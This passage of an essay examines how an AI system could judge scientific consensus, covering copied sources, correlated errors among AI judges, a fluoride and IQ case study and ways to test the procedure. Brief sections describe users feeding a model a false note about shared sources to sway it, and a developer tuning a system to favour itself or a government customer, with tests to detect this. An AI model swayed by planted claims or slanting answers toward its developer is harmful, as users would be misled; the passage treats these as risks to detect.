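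They then inserted claims into real news articles and ran both programs on them. The table gives the results for phi4.

| How the false claim spread | Accepted when phi4 saw every report | Accepted when it saw one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Articles reworded by AI | 67% | 14% |
| Articles reworded by AI with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that colluded without copying | 62% | 61% |

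The result for reprints looks better than it should, because the same program both identified the reprints and removed them. Removing copies also led the models to accept fewer true claims. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate for true claims fell from 34% to 24%, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept them. Phi4's rate fell by only 2.4 points.

The test for names and figures also missed most copying by people. It detected only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written different articles from the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. Statements by professional bodies may be just as hard to match. A society that endorses another body's review will probably add its own spokesperson and advice for its members, even if it reviewed no new evidence.

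None of this helps when outlets agree on a false claim without copying each other, because there are no copies to remove. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let through 99% of the false claims from colluding outlets. A consensus driven by incentives poses the same problem, even if nobody planned it, because each member can write an original statement.

### Does it help to ask several AI models?

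A system that is unsure whether it has weighed the evidence well could ask other models for a second opinion, but models' errors also tend to coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question, using pairs that already had a trusted verdict. Their main panel of ten judges consisted of five open models, each prompted in two styles. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so by the formula for the effective number of sources, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

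Better models made more correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

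Adding weaker models to a panel can make it more independent without making it more accurate. A panel of six leading models and five open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority verdict of the three leading models. A system should therefore consider both how accurate its advisers are and how often they make the same mistakes.

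Another test, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

These results come from judging answers and labels rather than disputed scientific claims, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over. But if several chatbots agree that a consensus is sound, it would be a mistake to treat each one as a separate expert.

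### Which step fails?

The answer depends on the model. Llama 3.2 and phi4 count copies of the same evidence as confirmation, even when given a note instructing them not to. For such models, removing copies from the input makes more sense than adding a warning about them.

GPT-5.5 can recognise when sources rely on the same trial, but it mainly fails to apply that information. A clear rule fixed this in the cases that Krishna and colleagues tested, so the problem seems to be the model's default behaviour rather than its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol didn't need such a rule in Shao and colleagues' test. Telling every model to count each source once would improve some and make others worse, so it would be better to test each model with and without the instruction first.

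For the strongest models, the main obstacle is probably finding out where the evidence came from. The most successful tests gave models this information. Krishna and colleagues provided trial identifiers, Zhang and colleagues said who had observed what, and Shao and colleagues stated the exact correlation. It is still unclear whether a current leading model could work out the same facts from ordinary papers and official statements.

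Current models should sometimes be able to tell them apart. Medical papers often give a trial's registration number, and a professional society may name the review behind its advice. A system that follows these references can find that ten endorsements rest on one set of studies. Institutions don't cite shared pressure to agree in this way, so a system has to look for evidence of it outside their statements.

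## How could the criteria guide what a system says?

An AI system could use the criteria to decide how firmly to state an official position, instead of always repeating it or always setting out both sides. The procedure proposed below combines lessons from past consensuses with the tests of current models. No published study appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Split the question into facts, predictions and values. Specialists' agreement is evidence about facts. On predictions it counts for as much as their forecasting record deserves, and on values it has no special weight.
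2. Find the exact claim that specialists or official bodies accept, who accepts it, and how sure they say they are.
3. Trace each report to the studies behind it, and count the studies.
4. Ask whether rewards or penalties would have produced the agreement anyway, and whether anyone with the opposite incentive reached the same result.
5. Judge the dissenters in the same way, including their data, their funding and their replies to objections.
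6. Check whatever can be checked, such as a figure or a missing trial, and let the system's own analysis count mainly where others could confirm it.
7. Choose a form of answer that fits the result.

Most questions don't need all seven steps. A system that has found several kinds of direct evidence for the exact claim, and no serious objection, can simply answer. The table suggests how to choose in other cases.

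| What the system finds | Form of answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent lines of evidence support the exact claim | Plain assertion | MMR and autism |
| The official position is mainly a precaution or a judgement | Attribution, with a word on what it rests on | Peanut advice in 2000 |
| Informed specialists read the direct evidence differently | Report of the split and what it turns on | The dioxin slides |
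| The official position goes beyond its evidence, or contains an error others can confirm | Flagged disagreement that still states the official position | "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" |

Current chatbots don't seem to vary their wording this much. In the test of medical answers that CIDRAP News described, chatbots did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, but they answered confidently throughout and refused only two of 250 questions.

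### When belief and advice should differ

A system can doubt a guideline and still advise people to follow it. Suppose a leaflet warns against taking two common drugs together, and the system thinks there is only a 30% chance that the warning is sound. Following it needlessly means buying a different painkiller, which we can count as a harm of 1. Ignoring a sound warning could cause serious bleeding, which we can count as 50. The expected harm is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from following the warning and 0.3 × 50 = 15 from ignoring it. The system should advise people to follow the warning unless the chance that it is sound falls below about 2%.

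The same reasoning can support more caution than officials recommend. In March 2020, a system might have rated the WHO's claim that COVID-19 was not airborne as probably correct and still suggested opening a window, because doing so takes almost no effort.

But the cautious choice may do harm that nobody has measured. In 2000 this calculation would have favoured keeping peanuts from infants, although avoidance turned out to cause more allergies. A system should check whether anyone has tested an official precaution before treating it as the safe option.

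When a system's belief and its advice differ, it should state both. It could say that the evidence for a drug warning is weak but that the possible harm makes the warning worth following. Hiding the doubt to make people comply would be dishonest, and it would add another confident endorsement to the web for later models to be trained on.

### Does fluoridated water lower children's intelligence?

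Many water systems add fluoride to prevent tooth decay. Utah and Florida banned the practice in 2025, and officials there cited research on IQ, according to the Ford School's *Community water fluoridation has no negative impact on cognitive function*.

The answer depends on the dose. The US Public Health Service recommends 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water (mg/L), and the WHO's guideline maximum is 1.5 mg/L. The US Environmental Protection Agency's legal limit for public water systems is 4.0 mg/L, whether the fluoride is natural or added (EPA, 2026).

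The question also combines several others. Two are factual: whether fluoride lowers IQ at 0.7 mg/L, and whether it does at 3 mg/L. A third requires predicting what would happen to children's teeth if a city stopped adding fluoride. A fourth, whether a city should treat everyone's water to protect their teeth, is partly a question of values.

#### What the official bodies concluded

The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) reviews evidence on harmful substances for the federal government. Its *NTP monograph on the state of the science concerning fluoride exposure* (2024) concluded, with moderate confidence, that levels above 1.5 mg/L are consistently linked to lower IQ in children, and called for more studies of lower levels. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), from a European Food Safety Authority committee, also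 found a link above 1.5 mg/L and judged the evidence below that level inconclusive. Neither body determined whether 0.7 mg/L is harmful.

Other organisations described the NTP's findings less carefully. The Safe Water Campaign's *New report confirms dangers of fluoride* (2024) claimed that the NTP had confirmed that fluoride lowers IQ and is as toxic as lead. The California Dental Association's *National toxicology program releases systematic review on fluoride exposure* (2024) claimed that the same document reaffirmed that fluoride at the recommended level is "safe and effective". But the NTP said in a statement quoted by Contemporary Pediatrics (2024) that it had not assessed fluoride's benefits, so it could not have reaffirmed that fluoride is effective. A system that relied on either organisation would report a finding that the NTP never made.

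#### How many separate sources are there?

A search would find at least four authorities that seem to support a link: the NTP, a meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics*, the European committee and a US federal court. They are far from independent. The same team wrote the NTP monograph and the meta-analysis from one systematic review, as team members Taylor, Eftim and colleagues explain in *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ*. The European committee made its own assessment, but it must have read many of the same studies.

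The court case adds almost no evidence about fluoride's safety. In 2024 a district judge found that fluoride at levels typical of US drinking water poses an unreasonable risk to health, according to Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*. But the judge had delayed the case to wait for the NTP's work, so his ruling partly repeats it. The Ninth Circuit threw out the ruling in May 2026. In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), it objected that the judge had insisted on evidence that both sides had agreed to do without, and told him to decide again using only the record of the first trial. That decision was about procedure, so it is no evidence that fluoride is safe, and a new ruling on the old record will provide little information about the current science.

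The studies themselves matter much more. *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025), the *JAMA Pediatrics* meta-analysis, covers 74 studies, 45 of them from China and none from the United States. It rates 52 as having a high risk of bias. In the 59 studies that compared group averages, children with more exposure scored almost 7 IQ points (0.45 standard deviations) lower. In the 12 of these with a low risk of bias, the difference was about 3 points. Weak studies therefore seem to exaggerate the link, but removing them doesn't eliminate it.

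At low doses, a system would have to read past the summary. Taylor and colleagues state there that in the better studies the association "remained inverse" below 1.5 mg/L in water, meaning that more fluoride went with lower IQ. The *International fluoride symposium*, a meeting report, stresses the same point. The meta-analysis's own table gives the detail:

| Studies of fluoride below 1.5 mg/L | Studies | Children | Estimate in standard deviations (95% range) |
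|---|---|---|---|
| In water, all studies | 7 | 2,832 | +0.05 (−0.36 to +0.45) |
| In water, low risk of bias | 3 | 879 | −0.32 (−0.91 to +0.26) |
| In urine, all studies | 5 | 4,219 | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.003) |

The two water estimates are compatible with considerable harm, no effect or a benefit. The urine result narrowly excludes zero and is the best evidence here for an effect at low exposure. But urine also reflects fluoride from food, tea and toothpaste, so 1.5 mg/L in urine is not the same exposure as 1.5 mg/L in water. Anyone can check this analysis against the table, so a system should rely on its own reasoning for analysis of this kind.

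#### The newer American studies

Several US studies have appeared since that search ended in October 2023. *Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2025) used a national sample of high school students. It found no harm, but it relied on achievement tests instead of IQ tests and estimated exposure from each school's location, according to Science News' *Fluoride in U.S. drinking water does not reduce IQ*. *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) then used IQ records and residential histories from Wisconsin and found no link between fluoridation and either IQ in adolescence or mental ability in later life.

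Their estimates of exposure are still rough. Psychiatric News' *U.S. levels of water fluoridation not linked with lower IQ* notes that they had no data on fluoride from other sources. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller. If half the participants drank fluoridated water and the records misclassified 20% of each group, a true difference of 2 IQ points would look like 1.2. The Wisconsin participants also finished high school in 1957, so they were born before any American city began fluoridating in 1945. The study therefore can't test exposure before birth, the period that worries researchers most.

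A study published in August 2026 did examine pregnancy. Katrina Simon's team compared fluoride levels in 2,514 mothers' local public water with their children's later test scores, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026). Scores for problem-solving, memory and attention fell as fluoride rose, but only above about 0.675 mg/L, where each additional 0.5 mg/L was associated with a score 3.36 points lower. Scores for vocabulary and other learned knowledge showed no link to fluoride.

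If the whole association were causal, water at 0.7 mg/L would lower a child's score by about 0.17 points compared with water at 0.675 mg/L. At 1.5 mg/L, the loss would be about 5.5 points. So even the most worrying American result implies very little harm at the recommended level. It gives more reason to worry about the legal limit, which Simon's team wants regulators to reconsider, according to AEGIS Dental Network's *Prenatal fluoride exposure may be linked to lower fluid reasoning*. The threshold appeared on one type of test in one data set and may be a chance finding, so other researchers need to look for it in other data.

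#### Incentives and dissent

Both sides have motives to defend their positions. Dental associations have promoted fluoridation for decades and would be embarrassed to withdraw their support. The American Dental Association reaffirmed that fluoridation is safe and beneficial as soon as the NTP monograph came out, according to ADA News' *National Toxicology Program releases fluoride exposure monograph*. On the other side, the Fluoride Action Network, a campaign group, nominated the topic for the NTP's review, as the National Academies noted, and was a plaintiff in the court case. But nominating a topic doesn't determine the review's findings, and the NTP had the National Academies review its draft.

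A system will need to treat the next official statement with more care. In August 2026 the EPA published its plan for a new assessment of fluoride's toxicity, which it is preparing with Kennedy's health department. The agency promises not to prejudge the outcome. But Kennedy has long opposed fluoridation, so without new studies, a finding that 0.7 mg/L is harmful would deserve less weight than a finding that it isn't.

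The dissent here is much better informed than the dissent over vaccines and autism. *Error Report #4*, by Jané, Heathers and Grimes, re-examined the meta-analysis's methods and underlying data, and Taylor and colleagues have published a reply to their critics. According to The Hospitalist, the journal printed two editorials that interpreted the results very differently. A system should therefore report the disagreement over low doses, but it has no reason to give the comparison with lead the same attention.

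#### From evidence to policy

Even a definite answer about fluoride's effect on IQ would not settle whether to fluoridate water. Cochrane's 2024 review *Does adding fluoride to water supplies prevent tooth decay?* suggests, from studies done since fluoride toothpaste became common, that fluoridation prevents decay in an average of about a quarter of a baby tooth per child. The estimate ranges from just below zero to about half a tooth, and Cochrane has low confidence in it. At a fluoride level of 0.7 mg/L, about 12% of people may have marks on their teeth that bother them. Only one eligible study examined what happens when a community stops fluoridating, and it was too weak to support a prediction.

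The epidemiologist David Savitz told Scientific American that the evidence for fluoridation's benefits in the United States is stronger than the evidence for its harms. That is consistent with Cochrane's low confidence, since the evidence of harm at 0.7 mg/L is weaker still. But a city also has to consider cost, access to dentists and how much its residents mind having no choice.

Advising one family is easier. Bennekou and colleagues set a safe fluoride intake of 3.3 mg a day from all sources for pregnant women. Two litres of water at 0.7 mg/L contain 1.4 mg. At 1.5 mg/L they contain 3 mg, which leaves only 0.3 mg for food and toothpaste, and at the US legal limit of 4 mg/L they contain 8 mg. A system may doubt that fluoride caused the lower scores in the high-dose studies and still tell a pregnant woman to avoid water above 1.5 mg/L, because another source of drinking water is usually cheap.

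A system could therefore answer:

> Fluoride probably doesn't lower IQ at the level recommended for US tap water, 0.7 mg per litre. Two US studies that followed people into later life found no effect, but some other studies report slightly lower scores, so a small effect is possible. Above 1.5 mg per litre, studies fairly consistently link fluoride to lower IQ, but most of them are weak and can't prove that fluoride is the cause. US law allows up to 4 mg, so if you are pregnant or have young children, you may want to check your supplier's figures or have your well tested, and consider other water if the level is above 1.5 mg. Whether a city should add fluoride also depends on the benefit to teeth, which is probably small, and on how people feel about treating everyone's water.

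### Couldn't cranks exploit the criteria?

Someone who wants to reject a sound consensus can usually find a test that it fails and talk only about that one. Suppose a system applies eight independent tests, and a sound consensus has a 20% chance of failing each. The consensus then has an 83% chance of failing at least one.

Counting failures helps the system tell a sound consensus from an unsound one. The same sound consensus has only a 20% chance of failing three or more tests, whereas an unsound one that fails each test half the time has an 86% chance. A few failures are serious enough to matter on their own, such as the state's treatment of Lysenko's critics. Otherwise, the system should run all the tests itself and apply them to the user's preferred side too. If an opponent of fluoridation mentions the dental associations' motives, the system should also discuss the Fluoride Action Network's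 motives.

Users can also invent the facts that the tests depend on. A false note that several reports came from one story made Gemini 2.5 Pro doubt most of them. A system should therefore check for a shared source instead of accepting a user's claim that one exists.

These defences won't stop everyone, and a rule such as "follow the WHO" gives a user much less to argue with. Developers could reasonably keep such rules where one wrong answer might kill someone and people give up little by following the official advice, as with the safe dose of a medicine.

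### Won't the answers be inconsistent?

The procedure requires judgement, so the same system may reach different results on different days. If it reports a split 80% of the time and plainly asserts an answer the other 20%, two people who ask the same question will get different kinds of answer 32% of the time. That seems unfair, and it encourages people to keep asking until they get the answer they want.

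A developer could reduce this by having the system assess each major dispute once, save the assessment with its reasons and sources, and use it for everyone until new evidence appears. A mistake would then reach every user. Publishing the assessments would let specialists find mistakes, which is hard when the reasoning disappears at the end of each conversation.

Fixed rules aren't always consistent over time either, as the CDC's reversal on autism showed.

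### What about the developers' own incentives?

A developer that chooses how strictly to apply the tests can favour itself. It might accept weak evidence that its products are safe, or report a "split" when a government customer dislikes the facts. This is harder to detect than it would be under a simple rule, because the developer can defend almost any single answer as a judgement call.

Outsiders can look for patterns across many answers. They could ask about a safety problem at one AI company, then change only the company's name and see whether the system is more lenient towards its own developer. They could do the same with two governments. On questions about its developer, a system should give little weight to its own opinion and rely mainly on outside sources. None of this would reveal a bias that all developers share, such as a preference for light regulation of AI, so some testers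 need to have no stake in the industry.

### How could researchers test the procedure?

One test would use the 146 overturned and 138 confirmed medical practices that Prasad and colleagues counted. Researchers could give a system only the evidence from before each trial and ask how likely the practice was to hold up. They could then score each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the practice held up, 0 if it didn't), with lower scores being better.

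| How the system answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| 95% for every practice, as strong deference would suggest | 0.47 |
| 50% for every practice | 0.25 |
| 70% for those that held up, 30% for those that didn't | 0.09 |

Deference looks worse here than it is, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt. It is fairer to compare the procedure with other methods on the same cases. Those cases must include confirmed practices, because a system that distrusted everything would do very well if tested only on reversals.

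The training data of current models probably includes the results of these trials. Removing the names of drugs and diseases may not prevent a model from recognising the trials. Researchers could run a cleaner test by training a model only on text from before a given date, such as 1980 for ulcers or 2000 for peanuts, and then asking it to assess the consensus of the time. Such a model would have less to learn from, so it might fail because it reasons badly and not because the procedure is wrong. Researchers would also have to exclude later editions of old books, whose introductions may reveal the answer.

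The number of cases also matters. With 20 consensuses, it would be hard to tell a system that was right 60% of the time from one that guessed, because chance alone typically moves the result by about 11 percentage points. With all 284 practices, chance moves it by about 3.

The closest existing work is about whether AI tools reflect a reversal after it has happened. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* examines tools that doctors use, such as OpenEvidence, in which a search step selects the documents given to the language model. It warns that standard search methods are likely to lag where the evidence is changing. A system with this problem could follow every step of the procedure correctly and still support an abandoned guideline, so researchers should test the search separately from the reasoning.

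Trials now under way offer a test because their results cannot be in the model's training data. Before the results appear, a system could state how likely each trial is to support current advice. For fluoride, it could estimate the chance that the next large study of pregnant women finds the threshold that Simon's team reported.

Researchers should also test what people take from the answers. They could show the fluoride answer above to a few hundred parents and ask how worried they would be about water at 0.7 mg/L and at 3 mg/L. If the answer left many parents afraid of ordinary tap water, or unconcerned about well water at 3 mg/L, its wording would need to change even if the system had judged the evidence correctly.
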